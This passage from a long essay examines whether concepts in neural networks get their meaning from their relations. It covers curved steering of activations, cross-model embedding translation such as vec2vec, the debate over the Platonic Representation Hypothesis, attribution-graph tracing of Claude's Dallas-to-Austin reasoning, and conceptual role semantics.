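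The researchers report a similar result for a small video model that predicts the movement of a car on a hill. Distances along its curve of activations had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along its curve of outputs, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. But here they calculated the output distances from distances between the same activations, so some agreement was guaranteed. The predicted images are better evidence. The car moved smoothly when the researchers steered along the curve, but it blurred and then jumped when they steered in a straight line.

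Drawing the curve also requires labelled examples and a known order, as Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) point out in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*. They offer a version that works without labelled averages. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested more abstract concepts, such as refusal or flattery. These concepts have no obvious order, and they are closer to what people who want to control a model usually care about.

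### Does the model exploit the arrangement?

Many philosophers hold that an internal structure can represent something by sharing its pattern of relations, as the distances between dots on a map match the distances between cities. But such matches are easy to find. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that the distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain happen to match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy, yet the frog's brain would not represent the asteroids. Philosophers usually also require the system to exploit the match, so that its success at some task depends on it.

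*Understanding Structural Representations*, by Artiga, discusses a test of whether a system exploits a match between two sets of relations. If weakening the match makes the system worse at its task, and strengthening it makes the system better, that is evidence that it does. A traveller with a map passes this test unless they ignore the distances on it. The visual cortex may fail it. Neighbouring cells in the primary visual cortex respond to nearby points in the visual field, possibly because this layout saves energy on connections. If so, moving a cell without changing its connections would not affect vision, and the brain would not be exploiting the layout. Artiga notes that Churchland and others have not yet shown that neural networks exploit the relations between their activations.

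Steering along a curve does not show this either. It moves one activation but leaves the arrangement of the others unchanged. A model with only a table of answers for different regions would behave the same way, answering "Wednesday" whenever the activation was near the average for Wednesday. Artiga makes a similar point about cells that respond to light. Their activity rises with brightness, but a list that pairs each level of activity with a light intensity and an effect could explain their success without reference to how the levels relate to one another.

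A more direct experiment would swap the positions of Tuesday and Friday and adjust the later layers so that each position still produced the right word. If the model then became worse at calendar arithmetic, that would show that its success had depended on the arrangement. Layer 28 is probably too late for this test, because the circle of answers that Feucht and colleagues found appears only after the model has computed the sum and may not help compute it.

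The addition itself is a better candidate for a computation that exploits the arrangement of the numbers. According to Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026), Llama's addition mechanism works on circular representations of numbers. On a circle with ten places, for example, 8 would be at 288 degrees and 6 at 216 degrees. Adding the angles gives 504 degrees, which is the same position as 144 degrees, the place for 4, the last digit of 14. A model that adds in this way depends on the arrangement, because the same calculation would give the wrong answer if the numbers were in a different order.

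Williams describes related evidence from questions about capital cities. Researchers found that adding one particular vector changed a model's answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The same vector could also change "China" to "Beijing", although it had no effect in 37% of cases. This suggests that models can use a constant difference between two points. Williams leaves open whether they are also sensitive to distances in general.

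Even if a model exploits an arrangement, we still have to ask what the arrangement represents. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but most people have not yet heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" succeeds at predicting text but fails at naming the capital. Williams argues that the relevant task depends on what training rewarded. Initial training rewards likely text, whether or not it is true, while later training on human ratings can reward answers for being true. The days of the week can't be used to tell whether an arrangement represents text or the world, because their order is the same in both.

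This account partly supports both sides. The relations between activations are part of what gives each one its content, but those relations must also match something outside the network, so the distances between activations are not enough on their own.

### Are manifolds just larger atoms?

Defenders of the view that features are directions can accept much of this. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah wrote that the definition of linearity in *Toy Models of Superposition* combined two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. Olah thinks the second claim matters much more. It requires that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature changes its intensity but not its meaning. A circle of weekdays can meet both requirements. Moving outwards from zero through Tuesday's point strengthens the representation of Tuesday, while moving around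 the circle changes the day.

On this view, a probe or steering vector for Tuesday still works because Tuesday has its own direction. Olah expected that most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features "with little change". Goodfire agrees that some definitions of "linear" allow curved geometry, so the disagreement is partly about what "linear" means.

The two models still differ, because Bhalla and colleagues require addition but not scaling. One of their artificial shapes is a flat disc centred on zero. Halving a point's distance from the centre gives a point that stands for a different value, not a weaker version of the same one. Such a feature would not be linear in Olah's sense. The circles that Engels and colleagues tested seem to fit Olah's definition better, because Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

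If shapes combine by addition, researchers can list them. The circle of weekdays and the surface of colours might be separate entries, and researchers could find, name and steer each without the other. This keeps much of the atomist's research programme but treats whole shapes as the atoms. It also suggests molecularism, a compromise on the content question. TUESDAY would depend on the other days in its circle but not on RED or SHEEP, so learning something new about sheep would not change what TUESDAY means.

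The experiments do not establish this compromise. Bhalla and colleagues write that meaning lies in the structure that latents form together, but their evidence, which covers how SAEs reconstruct activations and which latents are active at the same time, is about format rather than content.

It is also unclear whether the circle is a single entry. Olah suggests that representing midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday would be some evidence that a model has one continuous feature. By that standard, Llama's weekdays look more like seven features than one, because clock times moved its activation only slightly in Gupta and colleagues' experiments.

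## Matching concepts across models by their relations alone

Laakso and Cottrell could compare two colour networks because they knew which activations in the two networks came from the same colour sample. Without those pairings, they could not have lined up the two sets of activations, since the axes of separately trained networks do not correspond. Researchers have since learned to align models with fewer known pairs, first a few hundred and then none. If a concept's relations are enough to find it in another model, they at least identify the concept, and a relational theorist can argue that they also give it its meaning.

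### Landmarks that both models share

*Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication* (Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues, 2022) describes each item by its cosine similarity to a fixed set of other items, called anchors. The list of similarities is the item's relative representation.

Suppose two anchors have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an item has the activation (0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, so their cosine similarities are dot products, and the item's relative representation is (0.6, 0.8). A second model might have the same activations rotated by a quarter turn, which moves every (x, y) to (−y, x). The anchors become (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the item becomes (−0.8, 0.6). The item's dot products with the anchors are still 0.6 and 0.8, so its relative representation is the same in both models.

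One anchor would not have been enough, because an item at (0.6, −0.8) has the same similarity to the first anchor and differs only in its similarity to the second. In d dimensions, d anchors pointing in independent directions are enough to fix the direction of any item.

Moschella and colleagues first tried this on word embeddings from word2vec and a similar program, FastText, trained on different texts. They took about 20,000 words found in both vocabularies and used 300 as anchors. Before the conversion, a word's two lists of numbers had an average cosine similarity of about 0.01. Afterwards the average was 0.86, and a word's closest match in the other program was almost always the same word. Yet only about five or six of each word's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both programs. A word's relations can therefore identify it among thousands even when they differ a good deal between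 the two systems. This helps relational theorists who want sameness of meaning to come in degrees.

The researchers also used relative representations to join parts of different models, which is called stitching. In one experiment, they trained a classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones using the activations of an English language model. They then connected the classifier to Spanish, French and Japanese models without further training. The anchors were English reviews and their machine translations. The table gives F-scores, which measure accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100.

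| Language model | Ordinary coordinates | Relative representations |
|---|---|---|
| English | 91.5 | 90.1 |
| Spanish | 43.7 | 82.8 |
| French | 54.4 | 78.5 |
| Japanese | 48.7 | 65.7 |

With ordinary coordinates, the classifier did about as well as guessing on the other three languages. Matching sentences from Wikipedia also worked as anchors, with scores of 78.5, 70.4 and 66.3.

Rotating or reflecting a space leaves cosine similarities unchanged, but stretching it along one axis can change them. If the second model doubled every first coordinate, the item would be at (1.2, 0.8) and its description would change to (0.83, 0.55). Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* by rescaling each space so that activations vary equally in every direction before taking dot products. They also replaced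 random anchors with learned ones, each a weighted average of many items. When they connected a review classifier for an English model to a French model, the F-score was 92.0, compared with 68.6 for the original method and 93.8 for a classifier trained on the French model itself. In another test, they used four small language models and looked up each sentence from one model in another. The original method ranked the right sentence first less than 10% of the time for every pair of models, while the new method did so 82% to 96% of the time.

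The rescaling also helps with the problem that a linear transformation can change the similarities between word embeddings without affecting any output. In its exact form, the new measure stays the same under any reversible linear transformation. But the rescaling uses the spread of a particular sample, so the relations now depend on which items the researcher chose.

All these experiments started with anchors already known to match across the two models. The learned anchors need more known matches, since results on one image task kept improving until the researchers had supplied 5,000 to 10,000 matched images. The method resembles a mixed theory like Ned Block's because links to shared inputs fix some of the points, and relations to those points fix the rest.

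### Translation without matched examples

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used no anchors in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. Their method, vec2vec, translates between text-embedding models, which turn each passage into a single list of numbers. They ran a million passages through one model and a million different passages through another, all from a collection of search questions and Wikipedia answers. The translator received only the two sets of lists, without the texts or any matching pairs.

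The translator maps lists from both models into a shared space, and from there into either model's own space. Additional networks learn to tell translated lists from real ones, and training adjusts the translator until they cannot. Training uses similar networks to make lists from the two models look alike in the shared space. A list should also return unchanged after going into the shared space and back to its own model, or to the other model and back. Translation should preserve the dot product of any two lists.

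Only the requirement about dot products concerns the relations between passages. Without it, a translator could turn the list for every passage about cooking into a convincing list for a passage about football, and turn it back on the return trip. When Jha and colleagues dropped this requirement for one pair of models, the translator's accuracy fell from 91% to zero. Dropping the return-trip requirement or the check on the shared space had the same effect, so preserving the relations was necessary but not sufficient.

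To measure accuracy, the researchers took 8,192 new passages at a time and ranked the second model's real lists by their similarity to each translation. Across the 20 pairings of the five models, counting each direction separately, the right list came first for 82% to 100% of passages (top-1 accuracy). Its average rank was never worse than 5.2, compared with about 4,096 for guessing.

Six of the 20 pairs are not a real test because they connect three models based on the earlier model BERT, whose spaces are so alike that even untranslated lists were 99% or 100% accurate. For the other 14 pairs, untranslated lists did no better than guessing. The researchers also tried optimal transport, which looks for the best one-to-one pairing of two sets. This task was easier because they supplied the second model's lists for the same passages, but accuracy on those 14 pairs was still zero, with average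 ranks from about 2,700 to 3,900.

The translations were worse for unfamiliar material. Accuracy ranged from 53% to 100% on tweets and from 1% to 100% on medical records, which are full of terms that rarely appear in the training passages. Translations into CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, were right at most 35% of the time, and translations out of it at most 72%. When Jha and colleagues used 10,000 passages from one model instead of a million, accuracy for one pair of models was 1%, but it rose to 81% with 50,000 passages. Training was also unstable, so they ran it several times and kept the best result.

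It is hard to tell what information these networks rely on. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) got similar results with a more transparent method. It sorts each model's lists into 20 clusters of similar passages and makes a table of how similar the clusters' centres are to each other. It then looks for the pairing of clusters across the two models that makes their tables agree best.

For example, suppose one model has clusters for cooking, gardening and football. Cooking and gardening have a similarity of 0.6, cooking and football 0.2, and gardening and football 0.1. In the other model, unlabeled clusters X and Z have a similarity of 0.6, Y and Z 0.2, and X and Y 0.1. To score a pairing, we multiply the matching similarities and add up the results. If cooking is Z, gardening is X and football is Y, the score is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.41. Swapping cooking and gardening gives 0.36 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.40.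 The right pairing scores higher only because cooking is slightly more similar to football than gardening is.

Twenty clusters can be paired in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, and the search often makes mistakes, so Dar repeated it 30 times and combined the results. Dar then used the paired clusters as anchors to find a rough match for each passage in the other model, fitted a linear map, close to a rotation, to these matches, and improved it step by step. Top-1 accuracy was between 96% and 100% for all 20 model pairs, with only about 26,000 passages per model. One model pair needed 30 clusters instead of 20, and some runs in one direction still reached only about 90%.

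This is strong evidence that relations can identify a passage's counterpart in another model without the labels that Laakso and Cottrell needed. However, the matching may also depend on how often topics occur, which the clusters reflect along with how topics are related. Both models received passages from the same collection, so a topic that was common in one set was common in the other.

Identifying a concept by its relations also does not show that the relations give it its meaning. A fingerprint is enough to identify a person without making them who they are. An atomist can say that two models relate cooking to gardening in the same way because each has separately learned about both.

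### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis as a general reason to expect such matches. According to the hypothesis, neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even across images and text, because they all model the same reality. Jha and colleagues claim that researchers can learn to translate between models without any matched examples, and they describe this claim as a stronger version of the hypothesis.

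The main evidence came from captioned pictures. For each picture, Huh and colleagues found the nearest pictures in a vision model and the captions nearest to its caption in a language model, then counted how many neighbours the two lists shared. More capable language models shared more neighbours with vision models. This method relies on already knowing which caption belongs to which picture, so it measures how well the relations agree but does not test whether the relations alone are enough to find the right caption.

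*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. The problem mainly affects global measures such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which, like RSA, uses the similarities between all pairs of items. Suppose 1,024 captions are shuffled so that they are unrelated to their pictures. If the activations in both models vary equally along 100 dimensions, the expected CKA score is still about 0.10. With 400 dimensions, it is about 0.39. In contrast, two unrelated models share only about 1% of their ten nearest neighbours, however many dimensions they have. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which gives deeper models more chances to score well.

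To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times and repeated the procedure each time, including the choice of the best layers. Their threshold was the score that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceeded. They rescaled the scores so that this threshold became 0 and a perfect score was still 1. For example, a raw score of 0.46 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes (0.46 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 0.10, while a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10 becomes 0.22.

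Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures and ten neighbours for each. Before the correction, CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language model's capability. Afterwards that correlation fell to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The models matched in which items were close to one another, but not in the exact distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that models converge only on local neighbourhoods.

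*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a comparison of language models, gives another reason to distrust raw CKA scores. Models with random weights scored 0.864, while trained models scored 0.612. Models can therefore score high because they share an architecture, even if they have learned nothing.

### Neighbours, trees and distances

You, Jang and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the comparison between CKA and shared neighbours changes two things at once. Counting shared neighbours is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and uses them. They therefore added a global measure that ignores exact distances. In each model, they joined all 1,024 items into a tree with the smallest possible total length, then counted the links that two models' trees had in common. After the same correction for chance, all 204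 pairs of models had significant overlap, and the overlap generally rose with capability, as the number of shared neighbours did.

They then brought distances back in by giving each shared neighbour or link a weight of

exp(−|log(a ÷ b)| ÷ τ),

where a and b are its lengths in the two models, adjusted to a common scale, and τ sets how much disagreement to tolerate. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the weight is 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and almost zero when τ is 0.01. At these three settings, the scores for shared neighbours kept 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of their original size on average. The scores for trees kept 83.0%, 34.9% and 5.5%.

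Some decline was inevitable because any disagreement lowers the weight. The rise with capability also flattened as the standard became stricter, which is more informative. The same happened with 143 pairs of video and text models. These results suggest that models converge much more on which items are related, at both scales, than on distances.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that the tree captures less global structure than it seems to. The shortest tree must link each item to its nearest neighbour. If one of these links were missing, adding it and removing the item's other, longer link in the resulting loop would shorten the tree. About 88% of the links shared by the trees for vision and language models were these nearest-neighbour links. The overlap between trees therefore mostly repeats the overlap between nearest neighbours, and is only weak evidence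 of global agreement.

Shi and colleagues also found that correcting for chance can reverse a trend. In one family of language models, the correction changed the trend in CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. The correction's threshold comes from the highest score across all layers, which can grow faster with model size than the real score does. When they fixed the layers in advance, the corrected trend kept its original direction. Whether models converge globally is therefore still an open question.

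Agreement also depends on the number of items compared. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) extended the comparison to much larger collections, including one of a million captioned pictures, and found that agreement on a fixed number of neighbours collapsed. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this to a change of scale. In a collection of a thousand pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a dog might be other animals. In a collection of a million, they might all be dogs of the same breed in the same pose, and models may agree less about such fine distinctions. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection, agreement stayed close to stable.

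A relational theorist has to say which relations must match for two concepts to have the same meaning. Vision and language models differ considerably in what they mean if meaning consists in the exact distances between concepts, but they are becoming more alike if it consists in which concepts are near each other. Meaning could also consist in the order of the distances. Shi and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that two networks with different training objectives can learn the same order but different distances. The theorist needs a reason to prefer one of these standards besides the agreement it produces between models.

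### Which point is January?

Even perfect agreement on distances may not be enough to determine the labels. Suppose the twelve months lie at equal intervals around a circle, and someone erases their names. There are 479,001,600 ways to put the names back. Only 24 of them preserve the distance between every pair of months, because January can go at any of the twelve points and the other months can then follow clockwise or anticlockwise.

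If we know which point is January, only two labellings remain, one for each direction around the circle. Knowing a second month tells us which is correct, unless that month is July, which is opposite January and stays in the same place either way. Matched anchors provide this kind of outside information for relative representations.

Irregularities in the distances can also rule out labellings, without outside information. If March lies slightly closer to April than to February, and all the other months stay evenly spaced, only the correct labelling preserves the distances. If March is instead slightly further from the centre than the other months, two labellings preserve them, because the arrangement still matches its mirror image.

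Real data are irregular. The associations between months in Wikipedia are only approximately symmetrical, and Llama's representations of the weekdays are not evenly spaced. Such irregularities can help match two models only if both have them, and some may be accidents of one model or sample. Relations to other words, such as "Christmas" and "ski", could also help distinguish the months.

Dar's results suggest that spaces of text embeddings are, as a whole, irregular enough for clusters to be matched by their relations alone. If the spaces had a strong symmetry, several pairings of the clusters would score equally well, and the method would often return a wrong one. Such a method would fail on the Othello board because the board's symmetry is exact.

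Matching two models does not establish what either of them is about. Jha and colleagues could recover some of the content of emails from translated lists, but only because they had a second model they could run on readable texts. If two models had the same relations and nobody knew what either model's inputs were, the match would show only that their contents had the same structure.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make a similar objection to the Platonic hypothesis, based on the disjunction problem. Two models might both respond to foxes in poor light as they do to dogs, but their agreement would not show whether the response to foxes is a mistake. If it is a mistake, sharing it would even make the models more alike.

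The work of Gröger and colleagues, which Landau and Keren also cite as a practical illustration of this problem, is less closely connected to it than they suggest. Shuffling the captions tests whether two models agree more than they would by chance. Even if the models passed that test perfectly, it could still be unclear what their shared response means.

### Newman's objection

A relational theorist might try to extend the matching to the world. If the relations among a model's month representations matched those among the actual months and no other set of things, perhaps that match would make one of the representations about January. Bertrand Russell defended a related idea in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), that we can know the structure of the physical world but not the intrinsic nature of the things in it. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that anyone who knew only the structure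 would know almost nothing about that world.

Suppose we assign each of twelve spoons a different month, and call two spoons "neighbours" if their months are next to each other in the calendar. In logic a relation is a set of pairs, so this counts as a relation among the spoons, and it has exactly the structure of the year. We can copy an irregular structure too, because we can also assign each pair of spoons the exact distance between its two months. So when we claim that some relation among a group of things has a certain structure, we are claiming only that there are enough of them.

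This objection applies when someone claims that a model's structure matches the world's without specifying which relations in the world should match. It doesn't undermine matching one model to another, because Jha et al. and Dar specified the relation in advance, as the similarity between embeddings, and the two models' similarities might not have matched.

The usual reply is that only some relations count. February really follows January, while the spoons are neighbours only because we listed them that way. Russell accepted the objection and told Newman in a letter that he had always assumed some continuity in space and time between our perceptions and the physical world. In the 1980s the philosopher David Lewis argued that some properties and relations are more natural than others, and that this helps determine what our words refer to.

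The reply is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that structure alone fixes reference, since something else must determine which relations count. Even restricting the account to real relations may not be enough. An evenly spaced circle that fits the twelve months would fit the twelve hours on a clock face equally well, because the hours also follow one another in a cycle. The theorist therefore also needs the structure to be irregular enough to rule out the remaining alternatives.

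A similar restriction must apply inside the model. Its activations are related to one another in countless ways, and cosine similarity is just one that researchers find convenient. Landau and Keren argue that what a state represents depends partly on what the rest of the system does with it, so researchers need to study the mechanism as well as measure alignment. On this view, only the relations that affect the model's behaviour count.

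## The Texas feature and meaning as role in computation

Researchers can find out which relations affect a model's behaviour by tracing how features activate one another while the model works out an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave it the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have memorized this answer, or it might have worked out that the state is Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

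The researchers found evidence that the model reaches "Austin" both through Texas and directly from Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated features that make the model likely to name a capital, which the researchers labelled "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" features together activated "say Austin" features. Some Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly.

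A map of distances might show that TEXAS lies close to CALIFORNIA, while the trace shows what activates the Texas features and what effects they have. On some theories of meaning, these causes and effects matter more than distance.

### How to build an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes the information at each token. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the MLPs. It is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding an activation from itself. Each of its features reads from one layer and can help predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

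To study one prompt, the researchers swap the MLPs for the transcoder and hold the attention patterns fixed at their original values. They also add "error nodes", which make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one. An attribution graph has a node for each input token, active feature, error and likely next token. The strength of the arrow from feature s to feature t is

A = a × w,

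where a is how active s is and w is how strongly s pushes on t. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if that total passes a threshold.

Suppose a "say Austin" feature has a threshold of 4. A Texas feature with an activity of 2 and a weight of 1.5 contributes 3, and a "say a capital" feature with an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2. Their total of 5 is enough to activate the "say Austin" feature, but neither contribution would activate it alone.

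Real graphs can have millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the nodes and arrows that contribute least to the answer. They then group similar features by hand into "supernodes". "Texas" in the published diagram is one of these groups.

### Replacing Texas with California

The graph describes the imitation, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the real model after choosing their labels and groups. Suppressing the Dallas features made the Texas and "say Austin" features less active but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital.

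They then gave the model the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Some replacements for Texas that were not US states also worked but had to be activated more strongly, perhaps because they fit the circuit less well.

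The change in the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is good evidence that the answer depends on an intermediate step, because the method does not guarantee that change. The effects on other features are weaker evidence, because the method holds the early layers fixed in a way that guarantees some agreement with the graph.

An atomist and a relational theorist would both have predicted the result of the swap, so it doesn't show where the features get their meaning. The atomist can say that the California features already mean California because of what normally activates them, and that this explains the new answer. The relational theorist can say that leading to "Sacramento" in a question about capitals is part of what makes the features mean California.

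### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model does.

Ameisen and colleagues measured some of the gaps. They ran the transcoder version of a smaller, 18-layer model without error nodes or fixed attention, on prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. It predicted the same next token as the original model 50% of the time. In one representative graph, a measure that gives credit for partial explanations was 0.80, and a stricter one that rewards complete explanations was 0.61. Removing the less important nodes typically leaves a tenth of all nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about another 20%.

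The graph also treats the attention patterns as given, so it can leave out the most interesting step. When Claude answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature active on the text after "(B)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

The transcoder can also produce the right output through a different computation from the model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this on a small artificial network whose true computation was known. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts, and common sparsity penalties favored this replacement. If this happened with the Dallas sentence, the transcoder would be more likely to omit the Texas step than to add a false one, so the finding casts more doubt on the direct connections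 from Dallas to "Austin" than on the Texas step.

### The same steps in different units

Circuit researchers usually prefer learned features to a model's own neurons, because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons can work just as well. On a test of whether Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to their subjects, about 200 neurons accounted for almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb form. They also found small sets of neurons that carried out the steps from city to state to capital, and could change the model's answer by steering those neurons.

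Similar steps appear in two models, described in two kinds of unit. This supports treating the role in the computation as more basic than the particular direction or neuron that fills it, at least when the aim is to explain a model's answer.

In both studies, people decided which units belonged together. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this step. It profiles each neuron by the input words that drive it and the answers it promotes. It then compares two neurons' inputs and effects separately and combines the two similarities, a and b, as 2ab ÷ (a + b). If the neurons respond to nearly the same words (a = 0.9) but have very different effects (b = 0.1), the result is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. Neurons therefore count as similar only if both their inputs and their effects match, which comes close to a working definition of having the same role.

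With Llama's neurons sorted into 64 groups and none switched off, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Switching off one labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. "Austin" was still the most likely answer, so the model cannot depend on that group alone to produce it. Switching off most other groups had little effect. The method still needs a person to choose the number of groups.

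Other recent work has extended the graphs to new settings. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies them to a model that takes both pictures and text, and human experts derive the final circuit. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) applies them to models that answer from supplied documents. Correct answers tended to have deeper and better-connected graphs, while answers unfaithful to the documents had more fragmented ones. The pattern of connections therefore carries information that a list of active features would miss, but that information is about the quality of an answer, not what any feature means.

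### Conceptual role semantics

Conceptual role semantics treats this kind of pattern as the source of meaning. The physics equation f = ma is a standard example. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) explain in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that the equation relates force, mass and acceleration to each other rather than defining each separately. Most people who understand it could say little about what force or mass ultimately is. On this theory, they understand the terms because they know how to reason from one to another.

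Logical words are the clearest case. Anyone who accepts A and accepts B may conclude "A and B", and anyone who accepts "A and B" may conclude either one. Many supporters of the theory hold that to use "and" according to these rules is to mean *and* by it.

Piantadosi and Hill extend the idea to ordinary things with the example of a postage stamp. A stamp could be made of glass, too small to see, or larger than a house. It is a stamp, roughly, because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. STAMP is therefore tied to PAYMENT, LETTER and DELIVERY, and when credit cards became a form of payment, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with them. The theory also explains how "the morning star" and "the evening star" can differ in meaning although both refer to Venus, and how "perpetual motion machine" can mean something although no such machine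 could exist.

An atomist can reply to the stamp example that we may use our beliefs about payment and letters to recognize unusual stamps, without those beliefs being what makes our concept a concept of stamps.

Piantadosi and Hill were replying to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who imagined an octopus that learns to use words by listening in on two people's messages. The octopus might use "coconut" perfectly in conversation, but it could not pick out a coconut, so Bender and Koller concluded that it lacks the word's meaning. Piantadosi and Hill reply that it lacks only part of the meaning. They treat reference to the world as one optional part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and irrelevant to others. On this view, whether a language model has meanings depends on how its internal states relate to one another, and the fact that it was trained only on text does not settle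 the question.

### Is similarity a conceptual role?

Much of the evidence that Piantadosi and Hill cite about models' internal states concerns vector spaces. They mention word analogies, matches with human similarity judgements, and the alignment of word embeddings across languages. These are all relations, but they may not be the relations the theory is about.

Unlike similarity, inference often works in only one direction. DALLAS is as similar to TEXAS as TEXAS is to DALLAS, but we can infer that a house in Dallas is in Texas and not that a house in Texas is in Dallas. Many inferences also need several premises. In the Claude example, Texas leads to "Austin" only in combination with the request for a capital, and a table of similarities between pairs cannot record this. Differences between vectors capture more than similarities do because they have a direction, as with the vector that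 turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". However, showing that the model uses that vector required an intervention.

Causal effects also depend less on our choice of coordinates than cosine similarities do. Suppose the Texas feature writes (1, 1) into an activation, the California feature writes (1, −1), and a "say Austin" feature reads with the vector (1, 1). The dot products give effects on "say Austin" of 2 for Texas and 0 for California, and the two writing vectors have a cosine similarity of 0. If we double the first coordinate of every activation and halve the first number in the reading vector to compensate, Texas writes (2, 1), California writes (2, −1), and "say Austin" reads with (0.5, 1). The effects are still 2 and 0, but the cosine similarity between Texas and California rises to 0.6.

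A causal graph is therefore closer to what the theory requires. Piantadosi and Hill also cite Jeffrey Elman's view that a word's meaning is its effect on other mental states. Circuit tracing fits this view better than distances do. Their paper appeared before researchers had traced circuits like the Dallas one.

But a causal graph contains more than inferences. Lindsey and colleagues often found features that become active just before a likely word and make that word less likely, including one that discourages "Austin". These features may regulate the model's confidence, but their effects are not inferences. The theorist could count only steps that would be good inferences, such as the one from Dallas to Texas, but picking out those steps requires already knowing that the features are about Dallas and Texas, which the theory was supposed to explain.

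### Meaning as use in the network

Smith's view that a feature's meaning is its use in the network avoids some of this difficulty, because it concerns computation in general. Even if a model's computation divides into separate variables, each with its own direction, some of them may be like a loop counter, which we can understand only by understanding the program that uses it. Smith sees no reason to think language models lack such variables.

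Smith also doubts that this use is the same everywhere, so a single label might not be right for every circuit a feature takes part in. Lindsey and colleagues found a possible example in the Dallas graph, where one of the Texas features usually responds to text about law and government in Texas. Its connection with law hardly matters to the question about Dallas, but it could matter a great deal in another prompt. They describe the feature as having one consistent meaning with several facets, and different prompts use different facets. An atomist can accept that description, but on Smith's view the feature may just mean "Texas" in the Dallas circuit. The facts about the model are the same either way, so the dispute is about whether to assign meanings to features or to features within circuits.

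Smith goes further and suggests that circuits might be more fundamental than features, with features as a byproduct that the computation sometimes produces. If so, a catalogue of features would miss knowledge that exists only in how the model's parts work together.

### What activates a feature and what it causes

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at texts that activate it, which leaves out the other half of its role, its effect on the model's output. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs.

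*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares the two halves across thousands of features. A language model wrote some descriptions from the texts that most activated a feature and others from the words the feature promotes. The researchers then tested each description in two ways. In the input test, another model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five activated it more on average. In the output test, the researchers generated one set of texts with the feature turned up and one with each of two random features turned up. A judge had to pick the set that fitted the description, with a one in three chance of guessing correctly.

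Each kind of description generally did better on its own test. The gap varied by model and feature type, and the largest gaps were 15 to 30 percentage points. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests.

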